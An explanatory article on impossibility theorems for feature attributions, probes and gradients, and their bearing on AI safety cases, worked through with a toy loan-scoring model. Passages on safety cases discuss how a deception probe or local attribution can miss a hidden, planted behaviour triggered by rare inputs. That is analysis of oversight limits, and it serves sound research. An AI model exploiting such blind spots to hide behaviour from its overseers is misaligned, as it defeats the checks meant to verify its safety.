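# Impossibility theorems for post-hoc explanation and what they mean for AI safety cases

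## What are post-hoc explanations, impossibility theorems and safety cases?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's behaviour, produced after training and without changing the model. People need these explanations because the most accurate machine learning models are usually too large for anyone to read. A bank that scores loan applicants with a neural network can print out every number in the network and still be unable to tell an applicant why it rejected her. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) opens with similar cases from lending, graduate admissions and job interviews, and mentions a continuing legal debate over whether the people affected have a right to an explanation.

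In this field, an impossibility theorem is a proof that a certain kind of explanation cannot reliably answer a certain question about a model unless the person asking already knows something more about the model. Researchers have proved a series of these theorems since 2019. They matter for safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers can include explanations of how a model works as part of that evidence, and the theorems limit what anyone can infer from them.

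### Attributing a loan decision to its features

Suppose the bank's model reads three features of an applicant: income $x_1$, savings $x_2$ and debt $x_3$, each in units of 50,000 dollars. It computes the score

$$f(x) = 10\,\min(x_1, x_2) - 5\,\min(x_3, 1).$$

The first term depends on the smaller of income and savings, so neither helps without the other. Debt lowers the score up to the first unit, and any further debt has no effect. An applicant with $x = (1, 3, 2)$ scores 5. Real models have far more bends, but these two are enough for the standard methods to disagree.

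A feature attribution method gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one output. The simplest is the gradient, $\nabla f(x)$, which lists how fast the score changes with a small change in each feature. For this applicant it is $(10, 0, 0)$. Debt gets a zero, although it lowered her score by 5 points, because the score stops changing with debt before debt reaches her level.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, treated that zero as a defect. When people blame a cause, they argued, they implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without it, so an attribution needs a baseline: a reference input $x'$ that stands for absence. For an image this might be a black picture; here it can be an applicant with no income, savings or debt. Their method, Integrated Gradients, accumulates the slope along the straight line from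 the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x) = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\, d\alpha.$$

The slope in debt is −5 on the first half of that line and 0 on the second half. The average is −2.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives −5. Income gets 10. Savings get 0 because income is smaller than savings along the whole line.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, where it divides a team's earnings among the members. The features are the team. To apply the rule one must first say what a part of the team would earn alone, and the usual choice is the interventional value function

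$$v(J, x) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\big[f(x_J, X_{\bar J})\big].$$

In words: keep the applicant's own values for the features in the set $J$, draw the remaining ones from a baseline distribution $\mu$ (often the training data), and average the score. With $d$ features in all, the attribution to feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j(x) = \sum_{J \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|J|!\,(d-|J|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(J \cup \{j\}, x) - v(J, x)\big].$$

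The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $J$ come before $j$. So $\phi_j$ is the average change in score when $j$ is switched from its baseline to its actual value, taken over every order in which the features can be switched one at a time. With the all-zero applicant as the only baseline, income adds nothing if it is switched before savings and 10 points if it is switched after. Each happens in half the orderings, so income gets 5, and savings get 5 by the same reasoning.

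| Method | Income | Savings | Debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Integrated Gradients | 10 | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| SHAP | 5 | 5 | −5 | 5 |

Sundararajan and colleagues worked through a two-feature version of the split between income and savings, and thought it somewhat subjective which answer to prefer.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP do agree on the total, and it is no accident that the total equals the applicant's score minus the baseline's. Both methods have the sum property, which the literature also calls completeness or efficiency:

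$$\sum_j \phi_j(x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu} f(X).$$

This holds for SHAP because the successive changes in any one ordering lead from the baseline score to the applicant's score, and the intermediate scores cancel. For Integrated Gradients, it follows from applying the fundamental theorem of calculus along the line. The second proof needs more smoothness than the 2017 paper assumed, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) note in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which gives sufficient conditions.

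SHAP comes in two versions. Lundberg and Lee originally defined the value function by a conditional expectation, which averages the score only over people who share the applicant's values for the features in $J$. They used the interventional version as an approximation that holds when features are independent. The interventional version has since become more common because it is easier to compute. However, it scores invented applicants, such as a person with large savings and no income, and the training data may contain no one like them.

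### Explanations from inside the network

Other explanations use a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on one layer's activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether a loan applicant is over sixty. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and found that classes became steadily easier to separate in deeper layers. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but, as Sawant and Krejčí (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, it doesn't show how the model uses that information.

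Feature visualisation constructs an input that most strongly activates a chosen neuron or other unit, so that a person can look at the input and guess what the unit responds to. Guessing is often hard because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network meant to help with this. It represents a layer's activations as a combination of a few items from a long learned list, in the hope that each item stands for a single concept.

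A circuit is a subnetwork that researchers think produces a given behaviour. One well-known example in language models involves induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. If "Aunt Sally" has appeared once in a text, they make the model more likely to predict "Sally" after the next "Aunt". Research of this kind is called mechanistic interpretability, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) collects its unsettled questions.

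### The logical form of an impossibility theorem

Most of the theorems have the same form: for every method of a given kind, there is at least one model in a given class for which the method gives the wrong answer to a given question. "Method" here includes the rule a person uses to interpret the explanation.

A loan model whose only feature is income shows how such a proof can work. The baseline income is 0 and an applicant's income is 2. Model A awards 5 points per unit of income. Model B awards 20 points for the first unit and subtracts 10 for each further unit. Both models give the baseline 0 points and the applicant 10, so the sum property requires an attribution of 10 to income in both. But a slightly higher income would raise her score under A and lower it under B. Someone who sees only the score and the attribution cannot tell the models apart, so any prediction they make about the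 effect of a higher income will be wrong for one of them.

The result holds for every method of the stated kind. Switching from Integrated Gradients to SHAP doesn't avoid it, because the argument used only the sum property, and a cleverer interpretation of the number 10 doesn't help either. But the result doesn't cover other kinds of methods. The gradient at the applicant is 5 under A and −10 under B, so computing it distinguishes A from B, as does rerunning the model with a slightly higher income.

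Showing that a method fails on some model is much weaker than showing that it fails on every model. Bilodeau and colleagues remark that for any test it is trivial to find a model on which the test gives the right answer. The model on which a method fails may also differ from method to method. The theorem does not produce one model on which all methods fail, and for a yes-or-no question no such model could exist, since a rule that always answers "yes" is correct on every model for which "yes" is true. The proof therefore needs a pair of models with the same explanation and opposite behaviour.

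The class is the set of models the reader cannot rule out beforehand, which Günther and colleagues describe as the user's background knowledge. If the regulator allows only linear scoring rules, the class excludes model B. For a linear model with weights $w_j$ and independent features, SHAP gives $w_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$, so an attribution of 10 at a distance of 2 from the baseline means 5 points per unit, and the reader has good reason to conclude, correctly, that more income helps. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that for this reason nobody can prove an impossibility result covering all classes. A theorem about a huge class is easier to prove than one about a small class, but it is less informative for the owner of a particular model.

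The theorem therefore shows that the attribution alone does not justify concluding that more income helps. A reader who concludes this may be correct, but she needs a further premise that excludes B. An impossibility theorem does not show that a method fails on the model at hand, and the bank's model may well be A. Networks trained in the ordinary way on real data might mostly resemble A, and Bilodeau and colleagues say that their theory leaves room for structure in the data or the learning algorithm to help in practice. Whether it does has to be tested by experiment.

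### Sensitivity, specificity and guessing

Some theorems measure failure with sensitivity and specificity, two quantities from medical testing. For a test meant to flag models with a certain flaw, sensitivity is the share of flawed models it flags, and specificity is the share of models without the flaw that it leaves unflagged. Flagging every model gives 100% sensitivity but 0% specificity, and flagging none does the reverse, so a test has to be judged on both.

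Consider a "test" that ignores the model and flags with probability $\tau$. Its sensitivity is $\tau$ and its specificity is $1 - \tau$, so specificity equals one minus sensitivity. The converse holds too. If a test satisfies that equation, it flags sound models exactly as often as flawed ones, and a flag leaves the odds where they were:

$$\frac{P(\text{flawed} \mid \text{flag})}{P(\text{sound} \mid \text{flag})} = \frac{P(\text{flawed})}{P(\text{sound})} \times \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1 - \text{specificity}}.$$

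If 10 models in 1,000 are flawed, a test with 90% sensitivity and 10% specificity flags 9 of the 10 flawed models and 891 of the 990 sound ones. Only 1% of the 900 flagged models are flawed, the same rate as before testing. With 90% specificity, the test flags 9 flawed models and 99 sound ones, so a flagged model has about an 8% chance of being flawed.

Bilodeau and colleagues define sensitivity and specificity as worst cases over the model class, whereas the everyday definitions use averages. Let $h(e)$ be the probability that the test flags a model whose explanation is $e$. If a flawed model and a sound model share the explanation $e$, the worst-case sensitivity is at most $h(e)$ and the worst-case specificity is at most $1 - h(e)$. Worst-case specificity is therefore at most one minus worst-case sensitivity, which is no better a guarantee than random guessing gives. The test could still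 do well on most models, because these bounds don't limit its average performance.

### Claims about every input

Safety cases come from engineering, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces their formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four components of a safety case for advanced AI: objectives, arguments, evidence, and the scope within which the argument holds. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. One objective in the paper's illustrative sketch is to keep the yearly chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million.

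Safety cases are commonly structured as claims, arguments and evidence, which Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of the system, for instance that the model cannot perform some harmful task. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a set of test results. The argument is the rule for inferring the claim from the evidence. It is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise one AI framework for attaching evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without explaining why the evidence suffices.

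Suppose the claim in a safety case is that the model has no dangerous hidden behaviour, and the evidence is that a deception probe flagged nothing in 10,000 test conversations. The missing argument is that the probe would have flagged something in those conversations if the model had such a behaviour. Impossibility theorems bear on this argument but do not change the test results.

In older industries, engineers can often break a safety claim into claims about components whose behaviour they understand. Lee and colleagues observe that developers of large neural networks cannot do this, because they discover many capabilities only after training and cannot trace them to well-understood parts. A feature attribution is too narrow to substitute for this breakdown, because it concerns $f$ at a single input $x_0$. The claim about hidden behaviour covers every input $x$ that the model could receive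 in use: for all $x$, $f(x)$ is not dangerous. One bad prompt refutes the claim, but developers cannot establish it by testing every prompt, because a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about $10^{94}$ prompts of exactly twenty pieces.

Hidden behaviours make this worse because they are confined to unusual inputs. Suppose someone had planted a rule in the loan model to approve any applicant whose savings end in 4417. The gradient at any other applicant could give the exact slope there without revealing the rule. Probes and circuits appeal to safety researchers in large part because they describe more than one input at a time. But researchers train and check them on finite samples, so a claim about all inputs needs a premise about what the network does outside the sample.

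## Can a feature attribution show how a model behaves near an input?

The loan applicant in the earlier example owes 100,000 dollars, and both Integrated Gradients and SHAP attribute −5 points to her debt, compared with someone who has none. Repaying 40,000 dollars would not raise her score, though the −5 might lead her to expect it would, because the score does not respond to debt above 50,000. The gradient for debt is zero, which Sundararajan and colleagues considered a defect, but zero is the correct effect of that repayment.

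Many people consult attributions to answer questions like hers, about changes near one input. Bilodeau and colleagues give two examples: how income affects a model's predicted probability of loan default, and whether an image classifier relies on a watermark. The first belongs to algorithmic recourse, which concerns what a person could change to get a better decision. The second is a search for spurious features, which a model uses although they are unrelated to its task. Their main theorem dates from 2022 and appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024. It shows that, on moderately rich model classes, no attribution method with both the sum property and linearity can guarantee better answers to these questions than random guessing.

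### The user's question as a hypothesis test

Fix an input $x$, a feature $j$ and a distance $\delta$. A user interested in recourse wants to know whether the output rises or falls as $x_j$ increases by up to $\delta$. A user worried about a watermark wants to know whether the output changes at all when $x_j$ moves within $\delta$ of its present value. Either question picks out two groups of models: $\mathcal{F}_1$, for which the answer is yes, and $\mathcal{F}_0$, for which it is no. The user sees the attributions $\phi(f, x)$ and applies some rule $h$, which gives the probability of answering yes. The rule's worst-case specificity and sensitivity are

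$$\mathrm{Spec}(h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0}\big[1 - h(\phi(f,x))\big], \qquad \mathrm{Sens}(h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} h(\phi(f,x)).$$

Theorem 3.3 of Bilodeau and colleagues states that $\mathrm{Spec}(h) \le 1 - \mathrm{Sens}(h)$ for every rule $h$.

The linearity axiom concerns additive models, in which each feature makes its own separate contribution: $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$. For such a model, the axiom requires feature $j$ to receive the attribution it would get if $f_j$ were the whole model. Together with the sum property, this leaves a method no freedom on additive models:

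$$\phi_j(f, x) = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\big[f_j(X_j)\big].$$

Integrated Gradients and the interventional version of SHAP both satisfy the axiom. The paper leaves the conditional version of SHAP to future work.

The right-hand side contains the value of $f_j$ at the input and its average over the baseline, but not its slope at the input. Bilodeau and colleagues need two assumptions to turn this into a theorem. The baseline distribution must put some probability outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and the model class must be rich enough that a model's behaviour inside the neighbourhood can continue outside it along simple piecewise linear paths.

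### An example with one feature

Suppose a model $f$ has a single feature $t$, the input is $t = 0$, and the baseline is uniform on $[-1, 1]$. With only one feature, the sum property alone fixes the attribution at $f(0)$ minus the average of $f$ over $[-1, 1]$.

The models $f(t) = t$, $f(t) = -t$ and $f(t) = 0$ all output 0 at the input and average 0 over the baseline, so all three receive an attribution of 0. One of them rises at the input, one falls and one is flat. Now take a model that equals $t$ between −0.5 and 0.5 and then runs in a straight line up to 4 at each end:

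$$f(t) = t + 6\max(0,\, t - 0.5) + 10\max(0,\, -t - 0.5).$$

The average of $f$ over the interval is 1. The middle part contributes nothing because its positive and negative halves cancel. The left and right parts have average heights of 1.75 and 2.25, and each covers a quarter of the interval, so together they contribute $(1.75 + 2.25)/4 = 1$. The attribution is therefore $0 - 1 = -1$, although the model rises at the input. Its mirror image, $f(-t)$, has the same average and attribution but falls at the input.

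| Model | Baseline average | Attribution at 0 | Slope at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $-t$ | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bent model $f(t)$ | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Its mirror image $f(-t)$ | 1 | −1 | −1 |

An ordinary ReLU network can represent the bent model exactly with four units, each of which computes $\max(0, z)$.

Theorem 3.4 generalises the example. A simple version of its construction starts with any behaviour $g$ within $\delta$ of the input. Outside this neighbourhood, the model continues in a straight line on each side, rising by $c$ per unit of distance from the edge. Let $A$ be the baseline average when $c = 0$, and let $B$ be the average distance of baseline values from the neighbourhood, counting values inside it as zero. The baseline average is $A + cB$, so the attribution is $g(x) - A - cB$. The first assumption makes $B$ positive, and the second puts all these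 continuations in the model class. So $c$ can be chosen to produce any attribution for any local behaviour.

We can do this for both a rising $g$ and a falling one, with the same value at the input and the same target attribution. If there are other features, we make them contribute identically in both models, so by linearity their attributions are identical too. The two models then agree in their prediction at the input and in every attribution. Applying the earlier argument about a flawed and a sound model with the same explanation gives Theorem 3.3.

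A user who knows that the model is never steep enough for this construction can rule out the misleading version. In the example $B$ is 1/8, so shifting the attribution by one point takes an extra slope of 8 outside the neighbourhood. If the baseline overshot the neighbourhood by only a hundredth as much, the same shift would take an extra slope of 800. Günther and colleagues similarly found that explanations become informative once a model's gradients and curvature are bounded. A user can also choose a baseline inside the neighbourhood. If the baseline is the same applicant with slightly less income, the attribution to income is the difference between the two scores, which is correct for that one step.

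### Why the gradient can succeed

The gradient has neither the sum property nor any dependence on a baseline, so the theorem does not cover it. In the table it distinguishes all the pairs that the attribution confuses. Proposition 3.5 of Bilodeau and colleagues makes this precise for the infinitesimal question, whether the output rises or falls under sufficiently small changes. By the definition of a derivative,

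$$f(x + t) = f(x) + f'(x)\,t + \text{terms that shrink faster than } t,$$

so if the slope is not zero, its sign gives the right answer for every small enough $t$. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail at the same question however small the neighbourhood, because the construction above works for every positive $\delta$.

The proposition is weaker than it may seem, because its proof takes the distance $\delta$ from the differentiability of one particular model, so "small enough" means something different for each model. The function $t - 16t^3$ has slope 1 at zero, but its value falls from 0 at $t = 0$ to −1.5 at $t = 0.5$. An applicant who used the gradient to predict the effect of another half unit of income would get the direction wrong. If she knew a limit $M$ on the size of the second derivative, she could rely on the sign of the slope for all steps shorter than $2|f'(x)|/M$. Without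 such a limit, she knows only that the sign is correct within some unknown distance of her input.

These errors can be common, even among simple polynomials. Take $f(t) = at + bt^2$ with the input at 0 and the uniform baseline from before. The slope at the input is $a$, while the attribution is $-b/3$, which doesn't depend on $a$. If the signs of $a$ and $b$ are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the attribution has the wrong sign half the time. Real models need not resemble random polynomials, and this kind of result is relevant only to the extent that its assumed distribution over models is realistic.

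### Experiments on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the problem occurs in ordinary networks by examining attributions for neural networks trained on real data. They used both tasks, recourse and spurious features, because one can find the right answer by changing the feature and seeing what the network does.

Each method was scored with ROC curves. For a user who answers yes whenever an attribution exceeds a threshold, the curve plots sensitivity against one minus specificity as the threshold varies. Random guessing produces the diagonal, and a perfect test reaches the top left corner. The curves for SHAP and Integrated Gradients were often close to the diagonal.

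Three other methods, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, did better than chance in some of the comparisons. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on perturbed versions of the input. None of the three has the sum property, so their successes do not conflict with the theorem.

A worst-case theorem leaves open whether attributions track local behaviour in the networks that training produces. The experiments test this with ROC curves that average over trained networks, and in many cases the attributions did not track local behaviour. But the experiments used the simplest possible rule, a threshold on one number, so they don't show that nobody could extract more from the full set of attributions.

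### Each approximation fails in some neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, reached a related conclusion by treating explanations as approximations. They show that eight popular methods, including SHAP, LIME, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, fit a linear model to the network around an input. The methods differ in where they sample the network and in how they measure the error of the fit. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input. Integrated Gradients shrinks the whole input towards zero by a random factor, and KernelSHAP, a common way of estimating SHAP values, sets random groups of features to zero. Most of the points that Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP sample are far from the input, which explains why these methods give little information about the effect of small changes.

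The paper's "no free lunch" theorem starts from the distance between the network $f$ and the class $\mathcal{G}$ of simple models that can serve as explanations:

$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\, \max_{x}\, \ell(f, g, x),$$

where $\ell$ is the error of $g$ at $x$. This is the largest error that even the best simple model makes somewhere. Suppose a method returns $g^*$, which fits very well in one neighbourhood. Since $g^*$ belongs to $\mathcal{G}$, its largest error over all inputs is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$. Any neighbourhood that includes the point where this error occurs is one in which the explanation fails by that much.

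In the loan model, for example, the gradient gives a linear description of the score that is exact near the applicant: 5 points plus 10 for each additional unit of income. But if her savings fell from 3 units to 0.5, her score would drop to 0, while the linear description would still give 5.

Han and colleagues' theorem fixes the model and varies the neighbourhood, so it never rules out that an explanation is accurate in the neighbourhood the user cares about. Bilodeau and colleagues fix the neighbourhood and vary the model, so their result is more troubling for someone with a specific question. Han and colleagues' theorem has an exception for models in the simple class $\mathcal{G}$, where $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ is zero and an explanation can be accurate everywhere.

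Han and colleagues also trained a neural network with three hidden layers to predict life expectancy from 20 features of a country, and explained its predictions at 100 test points. They then perturbed the features that each method ranked as least important, since perturbing those features should barely change the prediction if the ranking is good. LIME, KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients and two similar methods performed best when the features were set to zero, while SmoothGrad and plain gradients performed best when small random noise was added. A method tends to score well when the test perturbs inputs the way the method does, so a good score on a deletion test, such as setting features to zero, is weak evidence that the method shows how the model responds to small changes.

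### Conditions under which attributions do track local behaviour

Later work has mostly left the theorem standing and looked for conditions that avoid it. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove a bound that works in the opposite direction. Their linearity axiom is a different one: the attribution of a sum of two models must be the sum of their attributions. They combine it with the sum property for a single baseline $x'$, a rule that features with no effect get zero, and a continuity condition, which says that two models with nearly equal outputs must get nearly equal attributions. If all inputs lie between 0 and 1, any such method satisfies

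$$\big\|\phi(x, f) - \nabla f(x) \odot (x - x')\big\| \le \tfrac{1}{2} L_x\, d\, M,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors feature by feature, $M$ is the greatest curvature of the model, $d$ is the number of features and $L_x$ comes from the continuity condition. For a model with little curvature, then, the attribution is close to the gradient multiplied by the distance from the baseline, and dividing by that distance recovers the slope.

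How much this helps depends on the size of the right-hand side, which grows with the number of features. An image can have many thousands. ReLU networks are harder to handle because they have sharp bends, where no second derivative exists. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest smoothing the network slightly and applying the bound to the smoothed version. But the less one smooths a bend, the greater its curvature, so the bound soon stops being useful for a network with pronounced bends, such as the model in the example above.

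Another option is to look at many attributions instead of one. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) discusses SHAP dependence plots, which show the SHAP value of one feature for many people. For an additive model, the SHAP value of feature $j$ is $f_j(x_j)$ minus a constant, so the plot shows the feature's true effect up to a vertical shift. The five models in the table are all additive, so such a plot would distinguish them.

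The plot can mislead when features interact. In the loan model, SHAP divides the 10 points per unit of matched income and savings equally between the two features. If an applicant with large savings raises her income from 0.5 to 1, her score rises by 5 points, but the SHAP value of income rises by only 2.5, because SHAP credits the other 2.5 to savings. To rely on the plot, the user would have to know that the model is close to additive, at least in the region of interest. Anyone who can compute attributions at many neighbouring inputs can also run the model at those inputs directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend for questions this concrete.

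### Language models

Nobody appears to have run the recourse and spurious-feature tests on a language model. In the closest work, *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) applied Integrated Gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B while it answered factual questions. OLMoE-1B-7B is a small open mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token (a word or piece of a word) through a few of its many subnetworks. As Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the real input, the model switches between subnetworks. The output jumps at each switch, and the gradient does not capture these jumps.

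The sum property therefore fails by a wide margin. Over 60 questions, the median gap between the total attribution and the actual change in output was 56% of that change with 20 integration steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When Nguyen held the choice of subnetworks fixed along the path, the gap fell steadily, from 37% at 50 steps to 17% at 200. Nguyen concludes that the impossibility theorem does not cover Integrated Gradients when it is applied to such a model.

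That is correct, but a method that violates the theorem's premise may still be unreliable, even though this theorem doesn't prove it. The theorem still applies to SHAP, because SHAP's sum property also holds for models with jumps.

The same paper reports better results for identifying which tokens matter. When Nguyen deleted tokens one at a time, starting with those Integrated Gradients ranked highest, the model's score for its original answer fell faster than under random deletion for 91% of the output tokens. In the reverse test, which reveals tokens in order of rank, the ranking beat random orders 78% of the time. So these attributions contain information about what happens when tokens are removed. But they may not predict the effect of rewording a prompt, for the reason the life expectancy experiment illustrates.

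Anyone applying feature attribution to a language model must also specify more precisely what they are asking. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. When Nguyen let these earlier output tokens receive attribution, they got 29% of the total, compared with 25% for the user's question. Excluding them changed about half of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens. The meaning of "near" is also unclear for text, because a word, unlike a number, can't be increased slightly. Integrated Gradients operates on the vectors that represent tokens, and most points between two such vectors don't correspond to any token.

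Language models may not satisfy the theorem's assumption about the model class either. The counterexamples are additive, and *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single-layer transformer, the simplest version of the architecture behind language models, cannot represent an additive function of its tokens except in trivial cases. The proof uses an input that repeats one token. Attention takes a weighted average over tokens, with weights that sum to one, so averaging identical vectors gives the same result however many there are. The output therefore stays constant as the input gets longer, whereas in an additive model each further copy would add its own contribution.

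This removes the ready-made counterexamples for one very simple kind of transformer, but it may be possible to build others. The proof compares inputs of different lengths and leaves out the position information that real models use, so it does not rule out additive behaviour among prompts of one fixed length. Leemann and colleagues interpret their result pessimistically. They argue that if no additive function can match a transformer, a list with one number per token cannot describe it accurately. They propose giving each token two numbers, one for its independent effect and one for its weight relative to the other tokens.

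## When does an explanation rule out anything about a model?

Even when a gradient gives the right direction for small steps, a loan applicant who doesn't know how small those steps must be may be unable to predict any score except her own. Günther and colleagues study this problem in general. Where Bilodeau and colleagues chose a question about the model in advance, they ask whether an explanation rules out anything about the model's predictions on other inputs.

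### Compatible models and excluded patterns

Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the model class, $f$ the model and $\mathcal{E}(f, x_0)$ the explanation of its output at $x_0$. The prediction alone leaves one set of models possible, and the explanation may shrink it:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}, \qquad \mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal{E}(g, x_0) = \mathcal{E}(f, x_0)\}.$$

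An explanation is non-trivial if $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ is strictly smaller, meaning that it excludes at least one model. An explanation that only repeats the score is trivial, even though it is perfectly faithful to the model. An explanation that someone invents without looking at the model is also trivial.

A non-trivial explanation can still rule out very little. For example, a decision tree sorts applicants by a sequence of threshold questions ("is income above 40,000?") and gives everyone in the same final group, or leaf, the same score. Its gradient is zero except exactly at a threshold. Learning that the gradient is zero for one applicant therefore excludes the trees with a threshold at precisely her income. But for any finite sample, lowering that threshold by a tiny fraction of a cent gives a tree that is not excluded and treats everyone else in the sample the same way.

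The definition of an informative explanation is therefore based on predictions. Suppose we draw $n$ further inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ at random from the data distribution. A model $g$'s predictions on them, $g(x_1), \dots, g(x_n)$, form a pattern. The explanation is uninformative if, with probability 1 and for every $n$, models in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ can produce every pattern that models in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ can. It is informative if, for some $n$, there is a positive probability of drawing inputs for which some model in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ produces a pattern that no model in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ can.

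The 2025 version of the paper, titled *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, used a different test. It compared the Rademacher complexity of the two sets, which measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels $\sigma_i = \pm 1$:

$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\sigma}\, \sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\, g(x_i).$$

If both sets can produce the same patterns, they fit random labels equally well, so an explanation that lowers complexity must be informative in the newer sense. But an informative explanation doesn't always lower complexity, because when outputs have no upper limit, both complexities can be infinite even though the explanation excludes some patterns.

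### Straight lines and slightly wiggly lines

Suppose a score depends only on income $t$, measured in units of 50,000 dollars. An applicant with $t = 1$ scores 50 points, and the gradient at that income is 20. If the regulator allows only linear models, the gradient rules out every model that gives her this score except $30 + 20t$, so an applicant with twice her income scores 70.

Now let the regulator also allow smooth ripples of less than a tenth of a point around a line. The class then contains

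$$g(t) = 60 - 10t + 0.05 \sin\big(600\,(t - 1)\big).$$

This model also gives 50 points at $t = 1$. Its slope there is $-10 + 0.05 \times 600 = 20$, because the ripple's slope of 30 outweighs the underlying line's slope of $-10$. But at $t = 2$ it gives about 40 points instead of 70.

Proposition 5.1 of Günther and colleagues shows that, for any number of features, gradients are informative on linear functions with bounded coefficients and uninformative on differentiable functions that stay within $\varepsilon$ of such a linear function. The proof of the second claim takes any sample and any model $g$ that matches $f$'s prediction at $x_0$. The sampled inputs almost surely differ from $x_0$, so some small ball around $x_0$ contains none of them. The proof replaces $g$ by $f$ near the centre of the ball and joins the two smoothly. The new model has the same gradient as $f$ at $x_0$ and the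 same predictions as $g$ on the whole sample. If the ball is small enough, the new model also stays within $\varepsilon$ of the same linear function as $g$.

### Results for four methods

The other theorems follow the same plan, each with its own repair.

| Explanation | Uninformative on | Informative on |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even with bounded slope; polynomials of any degree | Functions with bounded slope and curvature; polynomials with bounded degree and coefficients |
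| SHAP | Trees of any depth; additive models built from such trees | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | | Trees of any depth |
| Some counterfactual | Trees of any depth; continuous or differentiable functions | Trees of limited depth; functions with bounded slope |
| Nearest counterfactual | | Trees of any depth; continuous or differentiable functions |

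For gradients (Theorem 5.2), it is perhaps surprising that a limit on the slope doesn't help. A ripple can be arbitrarily low and still have the required slope at $x_0$, provided the slope changes fast enough. The reader needs a limit on that change. If the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, then

$$\big|g(x) - g(x_0) - \nabla g(x_0)^{\top}(x - x_0)\big| \le \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\|x - x_0\|^2.$$

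With $\beta = 10$, the applicant above could be sure that an income of 1.5 units would score between 58.75 and 61.25. The rippled model has a curvature of up to 18,000. If she knew only that limit, she could be sure of the direction of change only for raises of less than about 111 dollars. The gradient would still count as "informative", which is a low bar because the theorem's positive half holds for every finite $\beta$.

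A developer can also supply the missing limit along with the explanation. Günther and colleagues show that a gradient becomes informative on functions with bounded slope if the developer certifies how fast the gradient changes within a stated distance of $x_0$. They note that their results fit an observation from image classification, where the input gradients of ordinary networks often look like noise, while those of networks trained to resist small perturbations often make sense to people.

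SHAP seems better placed, since it averages the model over the whole population. By the sum property, anyone who knows the prediction and the SHAP values also knows the model's average output. Whether this helps depends on how freely the outputs can be rearranged without changing that average. Suppose a single feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, an applicant at 0.4 scores 0, and her SHAP value is −1. The average score is then 1. If the model is a tree with one threshold, the explanation rules out a score of 10 at 0.41, because the threshold would have to lie between 0.4 and 0.41 and everyone above it would score 10, for an average of at least 5.9. A tree of depth two can give that score and keep the average at 1, by assigning 10 between 0.405 and 0.415, 0 below that range and about 1.54 above it, so the explanation doesn't rule it out.

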